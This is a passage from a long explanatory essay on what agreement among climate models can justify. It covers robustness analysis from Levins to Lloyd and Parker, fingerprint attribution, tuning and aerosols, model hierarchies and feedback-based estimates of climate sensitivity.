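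Scientists can make more controlled comparisons within a single model. O'Loughlin describes a case at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, where a model's surface temperatures came out too high after scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was how it forms clouds, which depends on aerosols. O'Loughlin uses the case to criticize Lenhard and Winsberg's 2010 claim that the parts of a climate model interact so closely that nobody can say how much each contributes to an error. If that claim were right, replacing the cloud scheme would not isolate its effect either, because the new scheme would interact differently with the rest of the model. The case suggests that scientists can trace a result to one part of a model, though it takes a great deal of work.

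*Climate Models and Robustness Analysis* (Harris and Frigg 2022) reviews Schupbach's account along with others based on likelihoods and on independence. It concludes that philosophers and scientists don't yet fully understand what agreement among models can justify, and that the methods for using it are not yet mature.

Harris's thesis is more favorable to a different use of Schupbach's account. The account may work when the hypothesis is that some causal structure in the models reliably produces the result, rather than that the result is true of the real climate. For example, scientists could try one cloud scheme after another in a model and check whether added greenhouse gases still warm the simulated planet.

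## Can agreement support the mechanism that the models share?

Agreement can also help scientists find out which part of their models produces a result. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed this use for biologists, who can't model nature in full either. A faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. So biologists simplify, and then can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or the simplifications.

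Levins's remedy was to study one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models all lead to similar results, biologists have what Levins called a robust theorem, which depends little on the details of any one model. Levins accepted such a theorem as true even though each model's simplifications are false.

One of Levins's robust theorems is that species evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. He derived it from one model with two kinds of environment and another with a continuous range of environments. In both, he calculated which population would do best without including genetics, so he added a third model in which natural selection acts on a single gene.

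Levins also described two models that agree for a bad reason. Both imply that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. In both, a single number sets how fast a small population grows and how fast an overcrowded one crashes, which nobody had intended. Adding predation from outside to the simpler model can reverse the result. Levins found the flaw by asking why the models agreed, and counting them would not have revealed it.

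### The objection that models are not data

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this procedure doesn't involve looking at any data. If it could confirm a prediction, scientists could learn about the world just by comparing their own assumptions, and Orzack and Sober denied that this is possible.

Levins (1993) answered in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that a family of models has a constant part and a variable part, and that scientists have separate evidence for the constant part. The more plausible alternatives scientists try in the variable part, the better their reasons for thinking that the shared conclusion depends on the constant part. If they also have good reason to believe the constant part, they have strong support for the conclusion. Comparing models helps only to show that the conclusion depends on the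 constant part. Supporting the constant part itself requires observation and experiment, so Levins could accept that models without data confirm nothing about the world.

In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg gave robust theorems a standard form: other things being equal, if a certain causal structure is present, a certain effect will follow. In the climate case, if greenhouse gases affect the planet's energy budget as physics describes, then adding them will raise the global mean temperature. The theorem doesn't establish whether the real planet has that structure, or whether something else cancels the effect. Weisberg thought that comparing models identifies such theorems without confirming them, and that their support comes from evidence that the models' mathematical framework can represent systems of this kind.

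### Lloyd's causal core

Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, goes further than Weisberg and argues that the whole pattern of models and evidence can confirm a cause. Lloyd calls this pattern "model robustness", which requires much more than agreement:

1. A family of models shares a causal core. In climate models, this is the set of equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit radiation.
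2. The models differ in other assumptions, such as how they represent clouds and the mixing of the oceans.
3. Scientists have evidence for the core from outside the models, such as laboratory experiments.
4. They have some evidence for each of the differing assumptions, even if they can't tell which is best.
5. The models all produce the same result, and observations show that the result is correct.

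Lloyd thinks that when these conditions hold, scientists should be more confident that the core is at least part of the cause of what they observed.

Scientists can have evidence for several incompatible ways of representing clouds, because observations of clouds are incomplete and different observations favor different formulas. Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, describes research groups that use measurements to model individual clouds in detail, and then use those small models to improve the formulas in large climate models. For water vapor, instruments on land, at sea and on satellites have confirmed that the values in climate models are in the right range.

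Shared assumptions weaken the argument from agreement to a prediction because they might make all the models wrong together, but Lloyd's argument depends on a shared assumption because its conclusion is about that assumption. Suppose patients recover on ten different drug combinations that all include penicillin. Penicillin is a good candidate for the cause only because all ten contain it. But if all ten also contain aspirin, the comparison can't show which of the two drugs worked. Climate models share a great deal besides greenhouse physics, so their agreement alone can't single out greenhouse gases as the cause.

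Lloyd says that any variety among the models gives the core some support. That may be right, but if the models vary only a little, the support may be very weak. Lloyd also treats each model as a randomly chosen experiment, which is no more realistic here than in Parker's sampling argument.

### Warming with and without greenhouse gases

Lloyd's main example comes from the IPCC's 2007 report, which compared simulations of the twentieth century with thermometer records. Fourteen models produced 58 runs that included both human and natural causes. The average of these runs follows the observed temperatures well and shows a rise of about 0.8°C over the century. Five models produced another 19 runs that included only natural causes. These runs also agree with one another, but their temperatures are lower than those observed by the end of the century.

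Both sets of runs agree internally, so agreement can't be what favors the first set. Observations favor it, as Orzack and Sober would expect.

Lloyd describes the simulations with and without human factors as different families of models, only one of which has greenhouse gases as a cause. In practice, as Parker explains, researchers produce the natural-only runs by holding the human factors at preindustrial levels. The program still contains its equations for radiation, clouds and oceans. Keeping these equations makes the comparison more informative, because an error in how the model represents clouds or oceans that warmed the simulated planet regardless of greenhouse gases would warm the natural-only runs too. But the comparison would not reveal an error that exaggerates the response to greenhouse gases, since that error has little effect when the gases don't change.

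The models also disagree about the planet's absolute temperature. Vezér (2016), in *Computer models and the evidence of anthropogenic climate change*, points out that researchers studying the causes of warming usually compare changes from a baseline period instead. A model that is a degree too cold throughout can still be right about how much the planet warmed.

### Tuning and aerosols

A model's good match with twentieth-century warming is less impressive if modelers could have obtained it in several ways. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with very different climate sensitivities had all reproduced the observed warming. The more sensitive models tended to have a weaker total forcing from human activity, mostly because they assumed more cooling from aerosols.

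Warming over the century is roughly the forcing multiplied by the warming per unit of forcing. A model with a forcing of 2 watts per square meter and a response of 0.4°C per watt gives 0.8°C of warming, and so does a model with a forcing of 1 watt and a response of 0.8°C per watt. Both match the record, but at least one of them has both numbers wrong.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Scientists don't know the aerosol forcing precisely, and a group whose model matches the temperature record poorly may reasonably look again at its aerosols. Parker warns of a related problem, which is that when many uncertain causes are available, scientists may be able to explain almost any temperature record after the fact. A model's match with the real record is weaker evidence for the model if it could easily have matched a different record.

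Kiehl's finding weakens claims about how sensitive the climate is far more than the claim that greenhouse gases warm it. Both models in the example attribute the warming to greenhouse gases. The uncertainty about aerosols also doesn't help explain the warming without those gases. Aerosols cool the planet overall, so adding them to a model with only natural causes makes it match the record less well.

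Laboratory physics also answers the charge of tuning. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Tyndall's experiments showed that carbon dioxide and water vapor absorb radiant heat. Modelers take such properties of gases from laboratory measurements, so they can't adjust them to match the temperature record. However, laboratory measurements of gases can't establish how much the whole planet warms, because that also depends on how clouds and oceans respond.

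Models can also be tested against observations that nobody used to tune them. Lloyd's favorite example is the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. Benjamin Santer and colleagues reported in 2003 that simulations with human and natural causes matched the observed change in this height, while simulations with natural causes alone did not. According to Lloyd, modelers don't use this change to develop their models. However, the test is not entirely independent of the temperature record, because the height of the tropopause depends on the temperatures below and above it.

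Lloyd adds that the variables in a climate model affect one another, so adjusting the model to fit one of them often spoils the fit for others. If a model gets temperature, rainfall, winds and ocean currents roughly right, its success is therefore harder to explain by tuning than if it got only temperature right. Tuning is still possible, though, because modelers can adjust for more than one variable, and earlier sections described cloud errors that offset each other.

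### Fingerprints

Global mean temperature is poor evidence about causes, because many things can raise or lower it. Guy Callendar had argued that carbon dioxide from fuel was warming the planet, and in 1939 he wrote that temperatures over the next twenty years should provide valuable evidence. Global temperature then rose little from about 1941 to 1975, so someone who relied on that test alone would have rejected a correct idea.

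Scientists now look for fingerprints, the distinctive patterns of change that each cause produces across the globe, at different heights and over time. The best known is a cooling stratosphere above a warming surface. Extra carbon dioxide warms the surface and lower atmosphere by making it harder for heat to escape. In the stratosphere, where the air is thin, extra carbon dioxide mainly helps the air radiate heat to space, so the air cools. If the sun had grown brighter instead, both layers should have warmed.

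Measurements show that the stratosphere cooled over the late twentieth century. Ozone loss contributed, particularly in the lower stratosphere, so carbon dioxide alone does not explain the cooling there. Vezér cites research from 2006 showing that the atmosphere above the stratosphere has also cooled and contracted, as theory predicts when greenhouse gases increase.

The oceans provide another fingerprint. Tim Barnett and colleagues reported in 2005 that warming had spread down into them over the previous 40 years. Two climate models reproduced this when they included human causes, but natural causes and internal variability could not explain it. Ocean warming also counts against the simplest natural explanation of surface warming, that the heat came from the ocean, because the ocean would then have lost heat.

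To estimate how much each cause contributed, researchers fit the fingerprints to observations. Parker describes the procedure:

1. Researchers run climate models with one cause varying as it did historically and the others held fixed. The resulting pattern is that cause's fingerprint.
2. They multiply each fingerprint by a weight and add them together, choosing the weights that best match the observed changes.
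3. They check whether what remains unexplained is small enough to be internal variability.

A weight close to 1 means that the models simulated about the right size of response to that cause. If the models had the right pattern but responded twice as strongly as the real planet, the weight would be about 0.5. Unlike a simple comparison of temperature curves, the method can therefore correct an error in the size of a response, although it can't correct a wrong pattern in the same way.

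The patterns can also be too similar for researchers to separate reliably. Greenhouse gases warm much of the planet and aerosols cool much of it, so a large greenhouse warming with a large aerosol cooling may fit the observations about as well as a small warming with a small cooling. This is Kiehl's problem again, although the difference in patterns makes it less severe.

### How much warming greenhouse gases caused

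In its 2021 report, the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused between 1.0 and 2.0°C of warming since the late nineteenth century. It relied mainly on three studies, two that used average fingerprints from many climate models and one that took a more empirical approach. The IPCC chose the smallest range that covered the results of all three. Each study gave a 90% range, but the IPCC called the combined range only "likely" (at least 66%) to allow for uncertainties that the studies had left out. A separate estimate, based on forcing and ECS, was close to the others.

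The same report gave likely ranges of 0.8 to 1.3°C for warming from all human causes and 0.0 to 0.8°C for cooling from human causes other than greenhouse gases, mainly aerosols. The range for all human causes is half as wide as the one for greenhouse gases because estimating the total doesn't require separating greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling. The report put the contribution of natural forcings, such as the sun and volcanoes, within 0.1°C of zero.

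Some researchers have reached similar conclusions without climate models. In 2018 Chris Folland and colleagues used regression to relate monthly global temperatures from 1891 to 2015 to greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes, the sun and natural cycles such as El Niño. Known factors explained all the main variations, including three periods when warming slowed. The researchers then left out each slow period in turn, recalculated the relationship from the other years and used it to predict the missing temperatures, generally with good results. An error in how climate models represent clouds can't explain this success. But the method still depends on estimates of past forcing, including uncertain estimates for aerosols.

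Katzav (2013) raised a more serious objection to the fingerprint studies. Researchers estimate internal variability largely from simulations, so if the models understate it, researchers might attribute partly natural warming to greenhouse gases. Agreement among the models would not reveal this error. Parker reports that the NASA scientist Gavin Schmidt calculated a less than 0.02% chance that human activity caused under half the warming since 1950. But his calculation takes the IPCC's range as given, so it can't answer doubts about how researchers obtained it.

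Katzav accepted that scientists might have good evidence that human activity caused some of the warming, and disputed only whether they had good evidence that it caused more than half. Parker thinks more recent research may have answered this objection. Natural causes could account for most of the warming only if the models, the regression studies and the evidence from past climates were all badly misleading.

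A few people have suggested causes of climate change that climate models don't normally include, such as cosmic rays, which might affect how clouds form. Agreement among the models is no evidence against such a cause. Scientists had to test the cosmic ray hypothesis with laboratory experiments and observations, and the IPCC now has high confidence that the contribution of cosmic rays has been negligible.

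### Does the support come from agreement or from other evidence?

Most of the evidence so far would support greenhouse warming even if scientists had only one good climate model. *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation* (Lehtinen 2017) explains what further models can add. Evidence can support a claim indirectly by supporting a theory that implies it. For example, magnetic patterns in seafloor lava supported the theory of continental drift. That theory also implies that places had different climates as they moved, so the patterns are indirect evidence for those past climates.

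Nobody can observe future warming, so all the evidence for it is indirect. Suppose an Australian model is right about temperatures in the Tasman Sea and predicts future warming, while a European model is right about summer sea ice in the Arctic. If nobody has used the European model to predict future temperatures, its success with the ice does little to support the Australian model's prediction. Once researchers find that the European model predicts warming too, the sea-ice observations also support that prediction. The new agreement makes existing data relevant without adding any new data.

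Agreement also helps scientists decide which part of a model explains its success. If models with different cloud formulas all reproduce the observed warming, no particular formula is necessary for that result, so scientists attribute the success to what the models share. Lehtinen warns that formulas that look different may have a common component, which would then explain some of the success that scientists attribute to greenhouse gases. This is a practical concern because some parts of the models' code have not changed for decades.

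Lehtinen uses the same reasoning against Lloyd. If models reproduce the warming with either of two incompatible cloud formulas, neither formula is needed for the result, so evidence for one of them doesn't support the result. This is a good objection to Lloyd's fourth condition, but the condition still has a use. Evidence for the formulas shows that scientists have tried realistic alternatives, as Levins's first step requires.

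An invented example shows how agreement and other evidence work together. Suppose one model has matched the observed warming, and the reason could be a correct greenhouse core, an accident of its cloud formula, or tuning. A second model with a different cloud formula would also match with probability 0.9 if the core is correct, 0.2 if the first match was an accident, and 0.9 if it came from tuning, since modelers can tune the second model too. A fingerprint that nobody used for tuning would match with probability 0.9 if the core is correct and 0.2 otherwise.

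| Explanation of the first match | One model matches the warming | A second model also matches | One model also matches the fingerprint | Both kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The greenhouse core is correct | 50% | 65% | 82% | 89% |
| The cloud formula produced it by accident | 30% | 9% | 11% | 3% |
| Tuning produced it | 20% | 26% | 7% | 8% |

The second model nearly rules out the cloud formula as an explanation but makes tuning more probable. The fingerprint makes both less probable, so with these numbers it is stronger evidence than the second model. Adding more models tuned to the same record would help even less, because the cloud formula is already nearly ruled out and the probability of tuning would not change.

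Vezér defends a larger role for agreement. Parker had objected that a single model's result may be only weak evidence, and that scientists often don't know whether it is evidence at all. Vezér replies that many weak results can add up to strong evidence if they would be unlikely to agree on a false claim. For models alone, this assumes that the models are independent, which is disputed. The reply works better for claims about the causes of past warming, because the evidence also includes measurements of the oceans and upper atmosphere, so if one line of evidence fails, others remain.

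Vezér also argues that whether a model's result is evidence depends on the question. Scientists have good reason to trust the models' results about past warming because they can compare the models with many kinds of observation. Those comparisons don't give them the same reason to trust a model about rainfall in the 2090s.

### Do Parker and Lloyd disagree?

Parker finds no good argument that agreement should greatly increase confidence in unsettled predictions, while Lloyd concludes that model robustness provides confirmation. In *Robustness of climate models*, Stuart Gluck argues that these conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. Parker asks whether a prediction is more likely to be true because models agree on it, while Lloyd asks whether scientists have good reason to trust a type of model and the causal mechanism at its core.

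Gluck illustrates the difference with elections. Suppose one model predicts the winner from the economy, another from the candidates' popularity and a third from their policies. If all three predict the same winner, their variety is a reason to expect that result. But someone who wants a model to reuse in future elections needs to know which of these causes really matter, and would drop the models that rely on the wrong ones. For that purpose, it helps if the models share a well-supported cause.

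This explains why Parker wants models to be different and Lloyd wants them to have something in common. It also fits the claims they discuss, since Parker's conclusion is about numerical predictions that scientists haven't settled, while Lloyd's main example is warming that has already happened. When discussing the causes of that warming, Parker cites Lloyd's work and accepts that agreement across models and methods reduces doubts about their simplifications.

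Gluck adds that because greenhouse models are a robust type, their agreement that the 2090s will be more than 2°C warmer than the 1890s should increase our confidence in that claim. This is reasonable, but the greenhouse core that the models share supports the direction of the change much better than its size. The two simplified models in the aerosol example share this core and match the same past warming of 0.8°C, but with a future forcing of 4 watts per square meter, one would warm by 1.6°C and the other by 3.2°C.

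## What does agreement between simple and complex models add?

General circulation models run to millions of lines of code, and nobody can follow one from its equations to its results, but scientists can do this with a much simpler model. When a simple model and a complex one agree, the result probably doesn't come from a programming error, a lucky choice in tuning or an odd interaction between the complex model's parts, because the simple model has no such parts. The result also probably doesn't depend on the simple model leaving something out, if the complex model includes it. Another dozen general circulation models couldn't provide this kind of variety. But agreement means much less when the simple model takes its numbers from complex ones, as simple models often do.

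### From Arrhenius to the Charney report

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the ground would warm if the air contained more carbon dioxide. He worked by hand, one band of latitude at a time, from rough measurements of how much heat the gas absorbs. He accounted for warmer air holding more water vapor, but he treated the atmosphere as a single layer and assumed that clouds, winds and ocean currents would not change. He estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide would cause 5 to 6°C of warming.

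A single-layer model leaves out convection, the rising of warm air. Radiation alone would make the ground very hot and the upper air very cold, and convection reduces the difference. Syukuro Manabe included convection in a model of a single column of air that represented the whole planet. In 1967 he and Richard Wetherald doubled the carbon dioxide in the column and got about 2.4°C of warming, or 1.3°C if they kept the amount of water vapor constant. The model had no winds, seasons or geography, and its clouds never changed.

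In 1975 Manabe and Wetherald repeated the experiment in three dimensions, with boxes about 500 km across and simplified continents. In this model, winds carried heat toward the poles, and snow and ice could retreat. It warmed by 2.9°C. *Are GCMs obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022) describes Manabe's three-dimensional work as confirming the single-column result. The three-dimensional model showed that the circulation of the atmosphere doesn't cancel the warming, which a single-column model couldn't show. It didn't test how clouds respond to warming, because both models held them fixed.

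In July 1979 a small group of scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess this research. They produced the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report. They had only a handful of complex simulations, from Manabe's group and from James Hansen's at NASA, which produced about 2 to 4°C of warming. They compared these with simpler reasoning about each feedback, allowed for errors in the models, and put ECS near 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The range was therefore a judgment, and it was wider than the spread of the simulations.

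Hansen (2024) recalls that Charney was happy the two groups' global models disagreed, because he could then examine how different assumptions about physical processes affected the warming. But the models were less varied than their number suggests. Balaji and colleagues describe Charney's report as substantially based on Manabe's work, so much of the evidence from both simple and complex models came from one laboratory.

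### Adding one feedback at a time

Anyone can now repeat the simple part of Charney's reasoning with better numbers. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (2021), the relevant chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, put the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square meter. If nothing changed except temperature, the planet would shed an extra 3.22 watts per square meter to space for each degree of warming. Feedbacks that strengthen warming reduce that figure, so

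warming = 3.93 ÷ (3.22 − sum of the feedbacks)

The last column of the table shows the result when the newly added number is set to either end of its very likely range and the others stay at their best values.

| What the calculation includes | Extra heat shed per degree (W/m²) | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Warming at the ends of the new term's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra radiation from a warmer planet | 3.22 | 1.2°C | 1.2 to 1.3°C |
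| Plus water vapor and lapse rate (1.30) | 1.92 | 2.0°C | 1.9 to 2.3°C |
| Plus the reflectivity of snow and ice (0.35) | 1.57 | 2.5°C | 2.2 to 3.0°C |
| Plus clouds (0.42) | 1.15 | 3.4°C | 2.4 to 6.2°C |

Manabe and Wetherald's results follow the same steps: 1.3°C with constant water vapor, 2.4°C with increasing water vapor, and 2.9°C with melting snow and ice. The IPCC's best estimate of ECS is 3°C, somewhat below the table's final figure, because the IPCC also uses other kinds of evidence.

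The first row is nearly pure physics. A surface at 15°C radiates about 5.4 watts per square meter more for each degree it warms, and about 60% of what the surface radiates escapes to space. Multiplying the two gives about 3.3, close to the 3.22 from detailed calculations.

The second row depends on two effects that partly offset each other. Warmer air can hold more water vapor, a greenhouse gas that adds to the warming. Warming also changes the lapse rate, which is how fast temperature falls with height. In the tropics the upper air warms more than the surface and so sheds more heat, which weakens the warming. Models differ by about 0.2 watts per square meter per degree on each effect, but by only about 0.1 on their sum.

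Complex models have also tested an assumption behind the early calculations. Manabe and Wetherald assumed that relative humidity, the amount of water vapor in the air as a share of the most it can hold, would stay constant as the planet warmed. General circulation models don't make this assumption, because they calculate evaporation, rain and the movement of moisture. Yet in recent models, the feedback from changes in relative humidity averages 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Satellite measurements provide another check. They give a water vapor feedback of 1.85, plus or minus 0.32, compared with 1.77 in the models.

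Scientists agree that losing snow and ice strengthens warming, but the size of the effect is less certain, partly because Arctic clouds hide some of the change in reflectivity from space. Two satellite studies estimated the contribution of Arctic sea ice at 0.31 watts per square meter per degree, while a third estimated it at 0.16. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers accounted for clouds.

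The cloud figure of 0.42 is the sum of estimates for seven kinds of cloud response, which range from −0.15 to +0.22. The least certain response is the change in the area of tropical high cloud. Forster and colleagues' best estimate is that this response weakens warming, but they have only low confidence that it does.

Clouds matter so much partly because of the other feedbacks. Adding a cloud feedback of 0.42 directly to the first row would raise the warming only from 1.2 to 1.4°C. Adding it last raises the warming from 2.5 to 3.4°C, because the other feedbacks have already reduced the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming, so the same further reduction has a larger effect. The well-understood feedbacks therefore make the warming estimate more sensitive to uncertainty about clouds.

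The calculation also shows how wrong scientists would have to be about clouds for warming to be small. The cloud feedback would have to be about −1.05 to bring warming down to 1.5°C, while the bottom of the IPCC's very likely range is −0.10.

### Simulation and understanding

A calculation with four terms is easy to check but leaves out rain and storms, and a model that includes them is hard to understand. In 2005 the climate scientist Isaac Held argued in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* that his field had not found a way to connect the two kinds of model. Scientists simulate the climate by including as much as they can in a model, and they try to understand it by removing everything inessential. According to Held, they had done too little work on the models in between.

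Some parts of a climate model don't have this problem. Modelers can test the code for radiation in clear air separately, by comparing it with much slower calculations that treat each absorption line of each gas individually and rest on laboratory measurements. They have no comparable test for convection. Held says modelers try ideas based on experience, interests and prejudice, and often improve their models by luck. He calls this tinkering, without meaning it as an insult. One group may then have no idea why its simulation is better or worse than another's.

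Held compares climate science with molecular biology. Biologists study bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and much of what they learn applies to people because these organisms share ancestors with humans. Climate scientists have no natural series of simpler climates to study, so they have to build simple models themselves. They also have no equivalent of common descent to assure them that what happens in a simple model also happens in a complex one.

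Held's solution was a sequence of models, each adding one source of complexity, with many researchers studying the same few models closely. His example is a model of a rotating planet with a uniform surface, moisture and rain, but no clouds. It produced three different patterns of tropical rain when run with three different formulas for convection. The model is simple enough that researchers have some hope of finding out why the patterns differ.

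The same approach makes agreement easier to interpret. A one-column model and an Earth system model differ in hundreds of ways. If they agree, the added processes may have little effect, or several may have large effects that happen to cancel. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by adding the processes a few at a time. But as Katzav and Parker point out, most of today's models are not related in ways that anyone can trace. They also doubt that Held's approach can fully succeed, because any sufficiently detailed model needs parameterizations, and some of these will probably fail outside the conditions in which scientists developed them.

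Existing models also don't fall on a single scale from simple to complex. *A perspective on climate model hierarchies* (Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh et al., 2017) describes six separate scales of realism, for the equations of fluid motion, the planet's rotation, the ocean, the surface, convection and radiation. A model can be high on one and low on another. *Model hierarchies for understanding atmospheric circulation* (Maher, Gerber et al., 2019) instead groups models by the equations of motion, the processes included and the scales of space and time. It concludes that the right hierarchy depends on the question.

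Progress has been slowest on clouds. Held had called for a simple, widely used model in which clouds respond to warming and affect it in turn, but twelve years later Jeevanjee and colleagues could not find one. They blame the lack of agreed simple formulas for convection, cloud droplets and cloud cover. Reed, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Why idealized models are more important than ever in Earth system science*, warn that as the main models grow more complex, simplified versions become harder to maintain. Trumbore (2025), introducing their article, names machine learning and global simulations with a grid spacing of about a kilometer as two recent causes of added complexity.

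### Taking a process out

Scientists can also test whether a process is necessary for a result by switching it off in a complex model and seeing whether the result disappears. Jeevanjee and colleagues call this a mechanism-denial experiment.

The Arctic is warming faster than the rest of the planet, and the best-known explanation is the feedback from melting ice. To test whether that feedback is necessary, one researcher doubled the carbon dioxide on a simulated ice-free planet covered entirely by ocean. The high latitudes still warmed more than the rest of the planet. So faster warming in the Arctic doesn't require melting ice, though melting ice may well add to it.

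A more disputed case concerns the North Atlantic, whose surface temperature rises and falls over several decades. Many scientists attributed this to changes in the ocean's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. In 2015 Amy Clement and colleagues replaced the moving ocean in their models with a motionless layer of water, and the temperature swings looked much the same. This suggested that changes in circulation were not needed to produce the swings, but other researchers have challenged this conclusion. Any such test can mislead if two processes are each enough to produce a result, because removing one then changes little, even if it is the one at work in the real ocean.

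Another test is whether a proposed mechanism produces the same result in models of very different complexity. Researchers discovered a regular oscillation in the atmosphere over the Southern Hemisphere's middle latitudes and proposed that it came from an interaction between temperature differences and the heat that storms carry. They found nearly the same oscillation in a model with no moisture, a simplified moist model, a full general circulation model and observations. Clouds and rain can't be necessary for the oscillation, since the dry model has neither.

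A simple model can represent some processes in more detail than a complex one. Researchers using general circulation models found that clouds would strongly warm a planet frozen from pole to pole. They repeated the experiment in a model that lacked realistic geography but had a grid fine enough to simulate the rising air in clouds directly. Clouds warmed the planet in that model too. This is better evidence than a second general circulation model would have provided, because the result did not depend on parameterized convection, the most doubtful part of the original calculation.

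The conclusions of all these tests apply only to models until someone connects them with the real climate. *Quantification and interpretation of the climate variability record (2021)* requires anyone who starts with a simple model to show, at minimum, that the processes they find there also dominate in more complex models.

### Simple explanations that failed

Some simple explanations don't meet that requirement. In many energy balance models, once Arctic sea ice has shrunk to a certain size, the dark water around it absorbs so much sunlight that the remaining ice vanishes abruptly. It doesn't return until the planet is much colder than when it vanished. In general circulation models, the ice typically shrinks gradually as the planet warms and grows back if it cools.

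In 2015 Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman explained the difference by building a model of intermediate complexity. The energy balance models had no seasons. Another kind of simple model, which also lost its ice abruptly, had seasons but didn't let heat move between latitudes. Each process makes the ice more stable, and when the new model included realistic amounts of both, the abrupt loss disappeared. The two kinds of simple model had therefore agreed on a wrong result because each left out a different process that stabilizes the ice.

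Complex models don't always expose the mistake in a simple explanation. The jets, bands of fast wind in the middle latitudes, have shifted toward the poles, and scientists expected storm clouds to shift with them. Sunlight is weaker near the poles, so the clouds would reflect less of it, and the planet would warm further. Some clouds have shifted, but Forster and colleagues report that the overall effect on Earth's energy balance is small because changes in high and low clouds largely cancel. General circulation models don't reproduce this cancellation well, so their agreement with the simple explanation would have been poor evidence for it.

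Other simple ideas about clouds have held up. As the planet warms, the tops of high tropical clouds should rise to where the air is about as cold as it was at their old height. The clouds then radiate little more heat to space than before, even though the surface is warmer, and this strengthens warming. Most satellite studies support this idea, as do general circulation models and models that simulate individual clouds. The idea about the jets was just as plausible, so plausibility isn't enough without such checks.

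### What simple and complex models share

Nearly every model that predicts greenhouse warming, from single-column models to full Earth system models, relies on the same account of how gases absorb and emit radiation. Comparing the models therefore wouldn't reveal an error in that account. Agreement between simple and complex models makes it less likely that the predicted warming is an artifact of clouds, winds, tuning or grid size, which leaves radiation as the main possible source of error. Radiation in clear air is the part of a climate model that scientists can best test on its own. Lloyd's argument about the causal core needs this kind of support from outside the models.

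The numbers in a simple model are less independent of complex models than its equations are. The table's figure of 3.22 is the average for the latest generation of complex models. The figures for water vapor and for snow and ice also rely on such averages, though observations support them. For clouds, Forster and colleagues relied less on complex models than earlier IPCC reports had, and used satellite data and fine-scale cloud simulations instead. The calculation therefore shows why complex models produce about 3°C of warming, but it is only partly independent evidence that they are right.

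Maher and colleagues note that researchers often check simple models against complex ones because observations are scarce or, for the future, don't exist. If researchers adjust a simple model until it matches a complex one, later agreement between the two shows only that the adjustment worked.

The clearest case is the emulator, a simple, very fast model that the IPCC uses to estimate global temperature for large numbers of emissions paths. Researchers adjust emulators to match the IPCC's estimates of ECS, forcing and past warming, and the adjusted emulators reproduce the best estimate of past warming to within 5%. They are useful for applying the IPCC's conclusions consistently, but they can't be evidence for conclusions that researchers built into them.

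An emulator that still doesn't fit may be more informative. Forster and colleagues found that it is hard to make an emulator match both the IPCC's best estimate of aerosol cooling and the observed warming. In the two emulators that fitted best overall, the aerosol cooling was 8% and 12% too weak. The mismatch might come from the emulators' simplicity, or the IPCC's estimates might be slightly inconsistent with each other.

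Simplifying a model doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement about ECS either. Jeevanjee and colleagues cite studies in which models disagreed about sensitivity just as much after researchers switched off the parameterization of convection or covered the whole planet with ocean. In an even simpler model of a patch of tropical atmosphere, changing the size of the patch could change the sensitivity by a factor of two. So the uncertainty doesn't come only from the complexity of the largest models, and scientists don't yet know how to solve even a simple version of the problem.

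Agreement between simple and complex models supports the core claims most strongly. More carbon dioxide warms the planet in Arrhenius's hand calculation, in a model of a single column of air and in a full Earth system model, and these share few possible errors except in how they treat radiation. Simple physics and well-tested feedbacks account for roughly 2°C of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), and melting snow and ice probably add about half a degree. Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence of how much clouds add to that total.

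Agreement between simple and complex models adds the least support to regional claims, because most simple models don't represent individual regions. Simple models can sometimes explain broad patterns, such as faster warming at high latitudes, but for a question such as rainfall in Spain, there is often no simpler model to compare with a general circulation model.

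## How is agreement among models combined with evidence from outside them?

Agreement among models can't settle how much clouds add to warming, so scientists who estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) also use measurements of the real climate. For the simpler claim that the planet has warmed, such measurements are nearly enough alone. Vezér points to shrinking glaciers, rising seas, earlier spring snowmelt and moister air, which would be very unlikely to occur together if the planet weren't warming. ECS, the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide, is harder to estimate because nobody has observed it, and scientists need some kind of model to interpret every measurement that bears on it.

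Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. They estimated a measure similar to ECS, extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In long simulations, ECS averages about 6% higher than this measure, so the figures below slightly underestimate ECS.

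### Three lines of evidence

The first line of evidence adds up feedbacks, as in the calculation that started from 1.2°C and added clouds last. Sherwood and colleagues avoided taking a feedback's strength from general circulation models unless other evidence supported it. For clouds, they relied on satellite records of how clouds change as temperatures vary, and on simulations with grids fine enough to represent clouds directly. From this evidence, they estimated a most probable value of about 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6°C.

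Adding up feedbacks can miss one that nobody has thought of. Satellite measurements of how the whole planet's energy balance varies from year to year provide a check, because they should include the response of every kind of cloud. The best studies of these measurements found that the planet sheds an extra 1.13 to 1.25 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, close to the 1.30 from adding up feedbacks. But the check is rough. In one study, the estimate was 1.18 for 2001 to 2013 and only 0.27 for 2001 to 2015, both with wide margins of error.

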